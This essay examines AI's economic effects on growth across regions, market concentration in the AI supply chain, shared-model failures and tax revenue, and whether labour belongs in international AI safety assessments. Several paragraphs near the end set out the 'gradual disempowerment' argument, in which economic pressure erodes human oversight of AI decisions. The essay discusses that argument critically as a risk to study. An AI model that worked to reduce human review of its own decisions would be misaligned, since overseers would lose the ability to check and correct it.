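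Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment and government policy. The model gives the following increases in GDP after ten years.

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
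| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

"More than twice" is a generous reading of this table, and the paper's introduction says "up to twice". The American gain is exactly twice that of the low-income group, eight countries including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal, and the European gain is 1.6 times as large as that group's. The ratio exceeds two mainly in comparisons with the "rest of the world", a residual group of mostly poor countries for which the researchers reused the low-income values.

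The inequality also follows partly from the model's assumptions. The formula makes productivity gains proportional to preparedness and exposure, which are both higher in rich countries, so a result showing larger gains there was almost inevitable. The model does add an estimate of the size of the inequality. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues also conclude in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* that advanced economies will gain more in the short run, using data on 56 economies and 16 industries. Their result also depends on exposure and preparedness, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

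The divergence in the IMF paper is modest. If American output rises by 5.4% and low-income output by 2.7%, the ratio between them grows by 2.6% over ten years, or about a quarter of a percent a year. A poor country could make up for that with slightly faster growth from any other source. The difference looks much larger in absolute terms, since 5.4% of $60,000 is $3,240 a person and 2.7% of $2,000 is $54.

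Trade probably accounts for a good part of the gain in low-income countries. Their productivity increase under the formula, weighted by the size of each sector, is only about a quarter of the American one, yet their GDP rises by half as much as America's. In the model, they benefit from growth elsewhere as well as from using AI themselves.

The model also casts doubt on the argument about investment. In the model, AI makes health care and education cheaper in rich countries, so their overall prices fall relative to prices abroad and their exports become more competitive. Rich countries also invest more at home, but the improvement in exports outweighs this and their current account balances rise. This means they send more capital abroad on net, the opposite of what the 2025 Report warned about. But the model has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out the profits an American AI company would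 earn in Nigeria and the call centre a foreign investor decides not to build there.

Two further scenarios estimate how much policy could change these gains. If export controls or shortages halve the productivity gain in low-income and emerging economies other than China, their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. If these countries become as well prepared as the best in their group, the gap narrows but does not close, because their economies still have less work that AI can affect.

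The paper leaves out unemployment and inequality within countries. It also measures exposure by jobs, which may understate what AI could do for countries whose factories rely on robots, such as China.

### Why lower exposure means less disruption and less gain

Low exposure both protects workers and limits growth because AI can do less of the work. In a hypothetical rich country with 1,000 workers, 600 have exposed jobs, compared with 260 in a poor country with the same number of workers. If AI takes over a tenth of the work in exposed jobs, it frees up the time of 60 workers in the rich country and 26 in the poor one. Employers might dismiss these workers, but the extra output also comes from them, because they could do other work.

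Poor countries may lose jobs to AI without sharing in the savings, because some of the disruption can come from abroad. When an American company replaces its support agents in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the jobs and the United States gets the savings. In such cases, the decisions of foreign customers matter more than how exposed Filipino workers are to AI.

The jobs exposed to AI in a poorer country may also be unusually valuable to it. Research by the ILO and the World Bank, which the Panel cites, found that exposure to generative AI in Latin America is highest among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. A government that collects most of its income tax from such workers could lose a lot of revenue even if AI affected only a small share of the workforce.

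However, exposure figures leave out gains in places where no one yet does the work. A district with no eye doctor scores zero for that occupation, but it might benefit more from automated eye screening than a city with many specialists. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The programme worked because an existing care network treated the patients whom the software identified. The software was built for a single purpose, so this is weaker evidence about chatbots.

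### The case that AI could narrow the gaps

AI could help skilled workers in poorer countries compete for remote jobs. An accountant in Lagos who writes awkward English could use AI to send well-written reports to a client in London, and charge less than a local firm. The 2025 Report describes this as possible if poorer countries adopt AI widely. It gives no evidence that such workers have won business from richer countries, and the London client could use the same AI instead of hiring an outside accountant.

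A second reason for hope, with stronger evidence, is that AI may help less skilled workers. The customer support study that found the largest gains among less skilled agents mostly covered workers in the Philippines. The Panel also cites research in Kenya in which an AI system that supported clinicians improved outcomes. But the AI adviser for Kenyan business owners helped only those who were already doing well.

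Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines and adapt the model to its own language, and the developer can't withdraw it. But these models are harder to protect against misuse, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't see what they do. Users also still need chips to run the models. Bengio's team added that the available models often handle non-Western languages poorly, since their training data contain little of them.

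Cerutti and colleagues see grounds for optimism in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model at much lower cost than its rivals, and in M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service. M-Pesa let people send and save money by phone without a bank branch, so Kenya could skip a stage that rich countries had gone through. Poor countries would struggle to repeat either example with AI. DeepSeek comes from the country with the second-largest share of AI computing power, and M-Pesa replaced bank branches, whereas AI needs electricity and internet connections that many poor countries still lack. According to the Panel, 25% of people are offline.

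Falling costs could still help countries use AI, even if they do little to help them develop it. A country can benefit from cheap AI without training a leading model, but it would remain a customer, and the profits would go elsewhere. The Panel suggests that developing AI may now take coalitions of countries that pool money, data, computing power and talent.

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from rich countries, large companies and formal jobs. The Panel warns that policies based on this evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

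### Data labelling and "ghost work"

Some people in poorer countries already work for the AI industry, collecting, cleaning and labelling the large amounts of data that general-purpose models need. A worker might mark which photographs show violence, so that a filter can learn to block them, or read two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. The 2025 Report calls this "ghost work" because users of the finished product rarely know about it.

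Large technology companies usually buy the work through outsourcing firms. It can provide income where other jobs are scarce, but the contracts are often short, with few benefits and little legal protection. Platforms also move from country to country in search of cheaper labour. Studies cited by Bengio's team describe erratic schedules, heavy workloads and little chance of advancement. Some workers have to look at graphic material for hours, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.

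The usual measures of the divide, such as the number of models each country produces, leave out data labellers. If a labeller in Nairobi helps improve an American model, the model counts only towards the American total. The work also does little to build local capacity, because the contracts leave with the platform if it moves to a cheaper country. Developers increasingly use AI to generate and select training data, which could eventually reduce demand for simpler labelling.

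The 2025 Report gives no figures for the number of labellers or their pay. The 2026 Report no longer covers the subject. In one of its forewords, however, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. The Preliminary Report mentions data annotation only as one link in a global supply chain whose effects need further investigation.

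## Market concentration and dependence on a few AI suppliers

Poor countries depend on a few foreign AI suppliers, and companies in rich countries buy from the same ones. Bengio's 2025 Report covers this dependence under the heading "Market concentration and single points of failure", which combines two risks. One is that a few firms could gain economic and political power. The other is that many sectors could fail at once because they rely on the same model.

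The risk of overcharging and the risk of widespread failure can each exist without the other. If one company supplied every hospital with AI but ran ten unrelated models on separate machines, it could charge high prices, but a fault in one model would leave most hospitals working. If a hundred rival companies all resold the same free model, none of them could overcharge, but a flaw in that model would reach every customer. More competition would help lower prices in the first case but would not fix the flaw in the second.

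### How the assessments divided the subject

Market concentration and dependence on a few AI suppliers first appeared under one heading in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). It warned that general-purpose AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before, and named finance, cybersecurity and defence as sectors that could fail at the same time. The 2025 Report made the same argument but listed health care instead of defence. It added that there was still a consensus that concentration was high.

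The 2026 Report focuses more narrowly on emerging risks and has no section on market concentration. A note on the narrower scope lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered, but does not mention concentration. India's technology minister nevertheless wrote in a foreword that the new edition reviews "concentration of power". Bengio and colleagues kept a passage on single points of failure, in a chapter about obstacles to managing risk.

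The United Nations Panel's Preliminary Report has much more on concentration than on simultaneous failure, roughly the reverse of the 2026 Report. The second of the eight findings that open the Preliminary Report's review of the evidence is that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, and concentration comes up again in its chapters on economics, human rights and governance. A reader would need both reports to get most of the argument about power and most of the argument about breakdowns.

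### Why AI favours large developers

Developers pay much of the cost of a model before it has any customers, and answering each additional question then costs little. The 2025 Report reproduces estimates that training cost $930 for the first transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) in 2017 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Bengio and colleagues estimate that development costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Most of the money goes to computing power, data and a small pool of sought-after researchers.

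This favours developers with many users:

average cost per user = fixed cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user.

Suppose two developers each spend $500 million on a model of the same quality, and serving a user for a year costs $30.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Fixed cost per user | $5 | $100 |
| Cost of serving a user | $30 | $30 |
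| Average cost per user | $35 | $130 |

If a large and a small developer both charge users $60 a year, the large one makes a profit of $2.5 billion and the small one loses $350 million. At that price, a developer needs about 17 million users to break even, or 58 million if its next model costs 3.5 times as much to build.

The large developer's advantage is smaller when each user costs more to serve. Newer models often use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer, and an agent may work on one request for a long time. If serving a user costs $300 a year, the large developer's average cost per user becomes $305 and the small developer's becomes $400, which is about a third higher instead of almost four times as high. The 2025 Report's point about low costs per query therefore applies better to simple chatbots than to agents.

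User data can strengthen the leading developers further. They use people's questions and corrections to find where a model fails and improve the next version, which then attracts more users. Bengio calls this a network effect but doesn't estimate its size. The effect probably weakens as a company grows, because more of the new questions repeat earlier ones. Large technology companies also own data from their other services, which a new firm can't easily buy.

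The United Nations Panel describes a newer advantage in access to leading models, which increasingly matters for building the next generation. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies that make these models also keep more capable systems for internal use, so rivals cannot buy the same help.

Governments could give smaller developers money or computing power. But the 2025 Report warned that small firms become attractive purchases for large ones as they grow, so subsidies meant to increase competition may strengthen the large firms instead.

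### From chip machines to AI models

The AI supply chain is most concentrated at the start. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, and NVIDIA designs most of the chips that AI developers want. Cloud companies install those chips in data centres and rent them out. Model developers then sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

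| Step | Leading suppliers | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | 80% or more |
| Production of leading-edge chips | TSMC | 80% or more |
| Design of AI chips | NVIDIA | 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Top three companies | Over 60% |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | About 61% |
| Access to models through an API | Top three companies | Over 60% |

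The cloud figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and comes from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which reports data from the market research firm Synergy. The United Nations Panel gives the other shares, citing a 2025 OECD paper on competition in AI infrastructure.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures how concentrated each step is by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The latest cloud shares give a score of about 1,350, while any step in which one company has 80% of the market scores at least 6,400. By this measure, concentration is more serious in the chip industry than in cloud computing, although cloud companies get much of the attention.

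High markups can also compound along the supply chain. Suppose each of three successive suppliers adds 10% to what it pays and has no other costs. If a chip costs $100 to make, the final bill is $133. If each supplier has enough market power to add 50%, the bill is $338. The Panel warns that companies outside the AI industry that need its products also pay for such profits, which economists call rents. The translation office would help pay for them even if it never bought a chip.

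### Two thirds or three quarters?

The 2025 Report gives the share of cloud computing held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google as 67% in the main text and as over three quarters in a caption on the same page.

The text is right. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Stays Strong in Q2* (2024) gives the three companies 32%, 23% and 12% of the market, a total of 67%. CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft Battle Over $76B Q1 Cloud Market Share* reports the same total for the previous quarter. Synergy's figure for public cloud services alone, which leaves out machines that a provider hosts for a single customer, is 73%, still below three quarters.

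Market shares depend heavily on what counts as the market. Gartner (2025) looked only at rented basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, and gave Amazon 37.7%, Microsoft 23.9% and the top five companies together 82.1% for 2024. All these figures are only a rough guide to who controls the computing power for AI, because they include ordinary business computing, from payroll to web shops, and leave out the machines that companies use for themselves.

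The 67% is also a poor starting point for measuring change, because Synergy changed how it treated Microsoft in its next release, *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024). The later, lower figures therefore do not show a sudden loss of market share. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the top three 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. The shares Haranas reports for 2026 add up to 61%, though rounding could move that total by a point or so. Concentration among the top three has hardly changed over three years of very fast growth.

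### New entrants, cheaper models and open weights

Although the total was stable, Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time with 3%, and Anthropic entered with 2%. CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out AI chips, also has 2%.

These entrants have not yet weakened the leaders much. Cloud spending grew by 55% in that year to $168 billion a quarter, and the top three took about $35 billion of the roughly $60 billion increase. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will find it very hard to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. Two of the newcomers also develop leading models, so the growth in cloud competition comes partly from model developers entering the market. A new cloud company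 that buys NVIDIA chips gives customers another provider but does not reduce anybody's dependence on NVIDIA or TSMC.

Prices for a given quality of AI have dropped sharply. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Customers have benefited, but falling prices are weak evidence of competition unless they fall at least as fast as costs, because a monopolist whose costs collapse will usually cut its price too.

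Open-weight models are a better reason to doubt that a few companies can charge whatever they like. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. The United Nations Panel also lists open-weight developers in Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. If the translation office needs only last year's quality, it can threaten to switch to an open-weight model, which limits what its supplier can charge. A buyer that needs the newest model, for example to find security flaws before attackers do, has far fewer alternatives.

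An inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud computing was not working well, partly because customers found it hard to switch providers. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market.

### Power beyond prices

Companies with economic power over AI can also gain political power because they make decisions that affect the public. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations Panel. These firms therefore choose the training data and safeguards for most notable models, and decide when a model is safe enough to release and who may use it.

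Bengio is also concerned about influence across organisations. Suppose thousands of purchasing departments ask the same model to compare bids, and the model slightly favours well-known brands. No single department would notice, but small suppliers everywhere would lose contracts. The 2025 Report mentions two possible causes of such a bias, an accident of the training data or a deliberate choice by the developer. It also warns that a few companies or governments could use such a model for manipulation or censorship.

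The Panel adds that suppliers, or the governments that regulate them, could put pressure on a country by withdrawing its access to computing power. It also mentions regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to supervise it. Most of this is reasoning about what concentrated control makes possible. Market shares show who could do these things, but other evidence, such as records of lobbying or withdrawn access, is needed to show that anyone has done them.

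### When one fault reaches everyone

Reliance on the same model turns scattered failures into simultaneous ones. Suppose each of ten banks uses an AI system that breaks down on 1% of days. If the banks use separate systems with unrelated faults, the chance that all ten break down on the same day is

0.01 × 0.01 × … (ten times) = 10⁻²⁰,

which in practice means never. If they all use one system, the chance is 1%.

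| Per year | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns, counted bank by bank | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days with at least one bank affected | 35 | 3.65 |
| Days with all ten affected | Practically none | 3.65 |

If ten banks rely on the same AI supplier rather than ten different ones, the average bank is no worse off, and there are far fewer days on which anything goes wrong. Each bank's choice can therefore be sensible and the combined result still dangerous, because when all ten systems fail together, customers can't pay with another bank's card as they could if only one had failed.

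A shared system may also be more reliable, because its developer can afford more testing and can repair a fault for everyone at once. If it broke down on only 0.1% of days, the banks would have a tenth as many breakdowns in total, but all ten would still lose the system at the same time about once every three years. Whether that is better depends on how much more harm ten simultaneous breakdowns do than ten separate ones.

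Errors of judgement are harder to notice than breakdowns, so they can spread for much longer. If every bank uses the same model to assess loans, and the model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, all of them will lend too much to restaurants and may find out only when the restaurants stop repaying their loans.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Buying from two suppliers helps only if their models fail on different cases. Suppose a bank has a second model check the first, and each is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. If the second model is wrong in half the cases the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, which is 50 times as often.

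Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models have begun to process information in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, compared more than 350 models and found direct signs of shared weaknesses. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These results come from test questions rather than loan decisions, but they are a good reason not to assume that each additional supplier adds a full layer of protection.

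Suppliers can also depend on the same infrastructure. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. The largest recent shared failure, which did not involve general-purpose AI, happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. No AI model has yet caused a breakdown on that scale.

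### What financial authorities are worried about

British financial authorities are examining supplier concentration because banks already depend heavily on a few cloud companies. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of risk to the whole financial system. Parliament's Treasury Committee heard evidence that British firms rely too much on a few providers. The AI Consortium, which the Bank set up in 2025, made concentration among model suppliers one of its main subjects.

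These bodies have identified a way a crisis could spread, which is different from finding that one is likely. Their concern still exposes a weakness in ordinary contingency planning. Under British rules, a financial firm is expected to consider how it would replace a critical supplier. A bank's plan to switch from model A to model B may work in a test. But if A fails and every other bank has made the same plan, B receives several times its normal traffic and may fail too. No single firm can see how much the rest of the sector relies on the same suppliers, as *The AI Resilience Gap* points out, but a regulator could ask all of them.

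The 2025 Report suggested technical standards, audits and reporting requirements. These could make a breakdown less likely, but they would leave the banks just as dependent on the same model. Reducing that dependence would take separate suppliers or staff who can still do the work by hand, both of which cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

Nobody has an established method for predicting how an AI failure would spread from one sector to another, and Bengio called this a key gap in the evidence. Prediction is difficult partly because regulators, and even developers, often don't know which applications run on which model. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described the same problem and added that wider adoption had created more potential points of failure.

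### Who receives the profits and who collects the tax

Concentration also affects inequality because it influences how much of the gain from AI stays with the companies and countries that use it. The United Nations Panel notes that if income shifts from workers to capital held by a few firms in a few countries, governments that rely on taxing wages could run short of money.

The translation office shows how this could happen. If its AI tool replaces five of the ten translators, the daily wage bill falls from €1,400 to €700. Suppose the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and the foreign AI supplier pays no tax in the country. The table shows the tax collected on the €1,400 that used to go to wages.

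| Who receives the €700 | Tax on wages | Tax on extra profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translators, as before | €420 | None | €420 |
| The office's owner | €210 | €140 | €350 |
| Half the owner, half the supplier | €210 | €70 | €280 |
| The AI supplier | €210 | None | €210 |

Displacement alone reduces tax revenue by 17%, but the loss is 50% if the supplier has enough market power to take the whole saving. Competition between suppliers therefore matters for tax revenue as well as for the office's savings, though it doesn't help the five translators who lost their jobs. If they find new work at the same pay, the government collects at least as much tax as before. If they don't, it may also have to pay them unemployment benefits.

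If the supplier reports its profits in its home country, that country may gain what the office's country loses. The money goes first to shareholders there, so households that own no shares benefit only if the government taxes the profits and spends some of the revenue on them. The model developer may not keep much of the €700, because it has to pay a cloud company, which has to pay for chips. A large part of the profit could therefore end up with the near-monopolies at the start of the supply chain.

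Nobody has yet measured such a loss of tax revenue from AI. The Panel lists it among the questions that need deeper study, along with who owns each part of the supply chain and who captures the surplus. Governments could eventually use tax records to find part of the answer, but only if they can separate companies' payments for AI from their other purchases from the same few suppliers.

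## Whether economic effects belong in a safety assessment

Safety assessments usually deal with technology that fails or that people misuse. When an office replaces half its translators with software that works, neither has happened, so anyone who includes job losses in such an assessment needs a reason. The governments behind the two international assessments gave very different instructions on whether to cover economic effects.

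### What governments asked for

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments separated dangers at the frontier of AI from its wider effects. Bengio and colleagues quote the statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", with misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as examples. Among the wider effects, the governments mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Neither list includes job losses. The governments mentioned employment only as one of the areas where AI was already in use, along with housing, transport and others. They did welcome policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the "development gap". Read literally, the Declaration therefore offers more support for covering the AI divide than for covering unemployment.

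In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly gave the United Nations Panel the much wider task of covering opportunities and impacts as well as risks. A change in wages is an impact even if nobody considers it dangerous, so the Panel can write about economic effects without first showing that they are a safety problem.

Bengio's team needs to show that economic effects belong in a safety assessment. The 2025 Report gave the right to work, in Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as one reason to study the labour market. That reason no longer fits well, because the 2026 Report leaves human rights mainly to other assessments.

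### Why labour kept its section

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 Report to "emerging risks" after extensive consultation. They do not say why they kept labour or why they removed the sections on the AI divide and market concentration, so any explanation of those choices is an inference.

The criterion that a risk must arise at the frontier of AI capabilities does not settle which economic effects belong in a safety assessment. Effects on jobs qualify because they depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. Market concentration seems to qualify too, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. It is arguably closer to the frontier than the fall in freelance writing jobs that followed the release of a chatbot in 2022.

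The writers also did not apply the criterion strictly. They gave human autonomy its own section, and one of its main examples is the clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours without AI. Those clinicians had used narrow AI, software built for colonoscopies.

The choice makes more sense if the subjects are separated by cause. Jobs change because of what a model can do, whereas the AI divide and market concentration come mainly from who can pay for chips, data and researchers. An assessment of capabilities could reasonably cover jobs and leave the other two subjects to someone else. This distinction is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues do not draw it.

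The wish to complement the UN Panel, which Bengio mentions in the foreword, explains less. The Panel covers the divide and concentration at length, but it covers jobs too. The 2026 Report was also planned from February to July 2025, before the Panel existed, so Bengio's team could have known the Panel's likely remit but not what it would write.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute houses part of the Report's secretariat, and British policy may be one reason the next edition of the Report dropped bias. But the writers had full discretion over the content, so this may be a coincidence, and a focus on security would not explain why the Report kept labour.

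Some of the lost material still appears elsewhere in the Report. The labour section has a map of AI use by country and a passage on inequality between countries, and the chapter on risk management covers the cost of training. But these subjects no longer get the Report's standard treatment of a risk, which includes separate key findings, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers. Market concentration, for example, is not listed in the table of contents.

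### How much harm losing a job does

The simplest argument for covering jobs is that losing one can do severe and lasting harm. Bengio's 2025 Report cites lasting pay losses of 5% to 30%, which would be €2,000 to €12,000 a year for somebody who would otherwise earn €40,000.

According to studies cited in the 2025 Report, workers' risk of death rises by 50% to 100% in the year after they lose their jobs and stays 10% to 15% higher for the next 20 years. Other studies link job loss to depression, suicide and alcohol-related disease, and to poorer school results among the workers' children.

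Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, and 300 of them would normally die each year. The higher risk of death after job loss would add 150 to 300 deaths in the first year and 30 to 45 in each of the next 20, for a total of about 750 to 1,200. An industrial accident that killed that many people would clearly belong in a safety report.

The original studies, however, cover a particular kind of worker. The mortality figures come from Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, who followed long-serving men at Pennsylvania firms in the 1970s and 1980s. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan also studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania and found earnings losses of about 25% a year. Another cited study covers mass layoffs in the 1982 recession. Many of these people had skills that were worth most to their old employer, and they were looking for work at the same time as many others.

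These figures are therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen to a 50-year-old insurance clerk if AI spread through the whole industry. They probably exaggerate the harm to someone who loses a job after a year and can easily find another. They do not cover people who never got a first job, although payroll records show the clearest signs of an AI effect among the young.

The American setting may also have raised mortality, since workers there often lose their health insurance with their job. But Browning and Heinesen found higher mortality after plant closures in Denmark, which has public health care and generous unemployment benefits, so a welfare state does not seem to remove the risk.

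The severity of the harm to each displaced worker is a strong argument for including jobs in a safety assessment. How much weight that argument should carry overall depends on how many people AI displaces, which nobody yet knows. That uncertainty is a poor reason to leave jobs out, because the same assessments cover biological attacks and loss of control with even less evidence of how often they will happen.

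### Frontier capabilities and human control

Another argument for including economic effects is that the capabilities behind them also create other risks. An agent that can work unsupervised for a day is more useful to an attacker, harder for its operators to oversee and able to replace more of an employee's work. Bengio and colleagues already track the length of tasks that agents can complete, so they can warn about effects on jobs with little extra work. A labour ministry that waits for payroll data would learn of those effects later. The warning would be rough, because adoption and demand also affect employment.

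Economic pressure could also weaken human control over AI itself, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). The paper argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, organisations that keep relying on people fall behind, and ordinary people gradually lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system rebels.

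Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day and keeps one employee to check its decisions. At two minutes a claim, the employee can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so 760 go through with no human review. Checking them all would take five people. A rival that checks none has lower costs and can charge less, which gives the insurer a reason to drop its last reviewer. After a few years, it may have nobody who knows how to judge a claim.

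*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes this gradual route in its section on loss of control. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belong to the writing group of the 2026 Report, but its labour section does not include the argument. Bengio and colleagues come closest to it in the report's section on loss of control, where they warn that competition may lead companies to cut back on safeguards, and in the section on autonomy. There they mention that weaker human skills could make AI harder to oversee, and call the wider effects on society "highly speculative".

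That caution is justified because, although the pressure to remove human reviewers is plausible, nobody has shown that it would lead to a loss of control over a whole society. People also have influence as voters and owners, and a law could remove the rival's advantage by requiring every insurer to check a share of its claims. Still, if the argument is even partly right, the process would appear early in the labour market, and a safety assessment that ignored the labour market would miss an early warning.

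Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty go further in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025). They argue that the field focuses too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic misuse, and neglects AI's effects on people's livelihoods. They want support for workers who have to change jobs, payment for the use of creative work in training data, and global rules that favour workers. Their argument supports including jobs in a safety assessment, but labour ministries, courts and copyright offices would have to carry out most of their proposals, which somewhat strengthens the case for covering the subject elsewhere.

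### Who has the expertise

The ILO, the IMF and the OECD have studied labour markets for decades. Both assessments depend on their work, and restating it can introduce errors. For example, the claim that 60% of jobs in rich countries are exposed to "today's" AI relies on an index from 2021. A government might therefore reasonably prefer to read the IMF's work directly.

If the problem is a lack of expertise, the number of economists involved should matter. The published lists give affiliations but not disciplines, so the table below may miss some economists.

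| Group | Size | Economists who can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the 2026 Report, without the chair | 33 | Sam Manning and Lucia Velasco |
| Senior advisers to the 2026 Report | 24 | Daron Acemoglu |
| Informal reviewers of the 2026 Report | 71 | David Autor, Kevin Bryan and Anton Korinek |
| UN Panel | 40 | Leslie Teo |

At the United Nations briefing that launched the Preliminary Report, co-chair Maria Ressa said the Panel's members included economists, physicists, doctors, computer scientists and a philosopher. Teo, who works on language models at AI Singapore, trained as an economist and once worked at the IMF. None of the Panel's 40 members is known mainly for research on labour markets, but several of the economists who worked on the 2026 Report are.

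The assessment with the narrower scope has more expertise on jobs than the one whose mandate clearly includes them. This seems to have lowered the quality of the Panel's report, which misreported a productivity forecast and merged two separate experiments by Korinek and Suh. A specialist would probably have caught both mistakes. Haste may also have contributed, since Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

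The labour institutions have the opposite weakness, in that they know less about AI. The ILO's researchers, for example, had to lower their 2023 AI exposure scores for some clerical tasks after two years of practical experience. Safety researchers test AI systems all the time and are better placed to judge what the next ones will do. A safety assessment's limited expertise in economics is therefore a better argument for recruiting more economists, or for asking the ILO to write the chapter jointly, than for having no chapter.

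### When the harm comes with the benefit

Bengio and colleagues point out that the risks to jobs and the productivity gains often come from the same uses of AI. Calling these economic effects a "risk" therefore leaves out the benefits, whereas a biological weapon has no benefits to weigh against the harm.

In the translation office, five translators together lose €700 a day, and the owner and the software supplier gain the same amount. If all five find new work at the same pay, the country has as many translations as before plus whatever they now produce. If none does, it has as many translations as before and five unemployed people. A chapter on risk would record five lost jobs in both cases.

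The 2025 Report acknowledged this limit and did not try to assess all the benefits of AI. The UN Panel can cover more, and its focus on tasks, new work and job quality more fairly describes a change with winners and losers. But safety work often deals with a mixture of harm and benefit. AI models that find old flaws in operating systems help both defenders and attackers, and nobody suggests removing cyberattacks from the assessments for that reason.

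A related objection is that the economic outcome depends more on policy than on the model. The same AI system could lead to layoffs in a country with weak demand and to shorter working hours in one with strong unions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms the economy. The economist Jason Furman has argued that policy for the future of work should build on what is known about its past and present, an approach that would leave the subject largely to existing labour policy.

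Neither view requires a safety assessment to ignore jobs. Kapoor helped write the 2026 Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Other harms also depend on what happens outside the model. The damage from a cyberattack depends on how quickly hospitals and banks repair their software, and the danger from a designed virus depends partly on whether companies screen DNA orders. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann made the resilience of society a separate area of safety research because the previous year's incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough, and by that reasoning unemployment insurance is also a form of resilience.

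### Does breadth dilute attention?

Some people worry that if a report covers everything, readers will overlook the few risks that could kill millions. Bengio made a mild version of this argument in the foreword to the 2026 Report, where he said rigorous analysis is especially valuable for emerging risks because they are so uncertain.

The labour section takes up only about five of the roughly 130 pages between the introduction and the conclusion, or 4%. Dropping it would have shortened the Report slightly without changing its coverage of biological weapons.

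A press conference has room for fewer topics than a long document. At the launch of the Preliminary Report, Ressa chose three headlines: AI progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. Neither Ressa nor Bengio mentioned jobs or wages in their opening statements at the United Nations briefing. In this case the economic chapter did not draw attention away from catastrophic risks. If anything, the other risks crowded out jobs, although market power was covered in the headline about concentrating power.

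Politics may be a better reason for caution. Bengio told the reporters that policy recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to present evidence. Jobs are a central subject of domestic politics in almost every country, so even a plain statement about layoffs can look like support for one party. Ressa added that the report contains the minimum all the members could agree on. This may help explain why the Panel reached no clear conclusion on jobs, although the evidence is also mixed.

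### What other safety documents include

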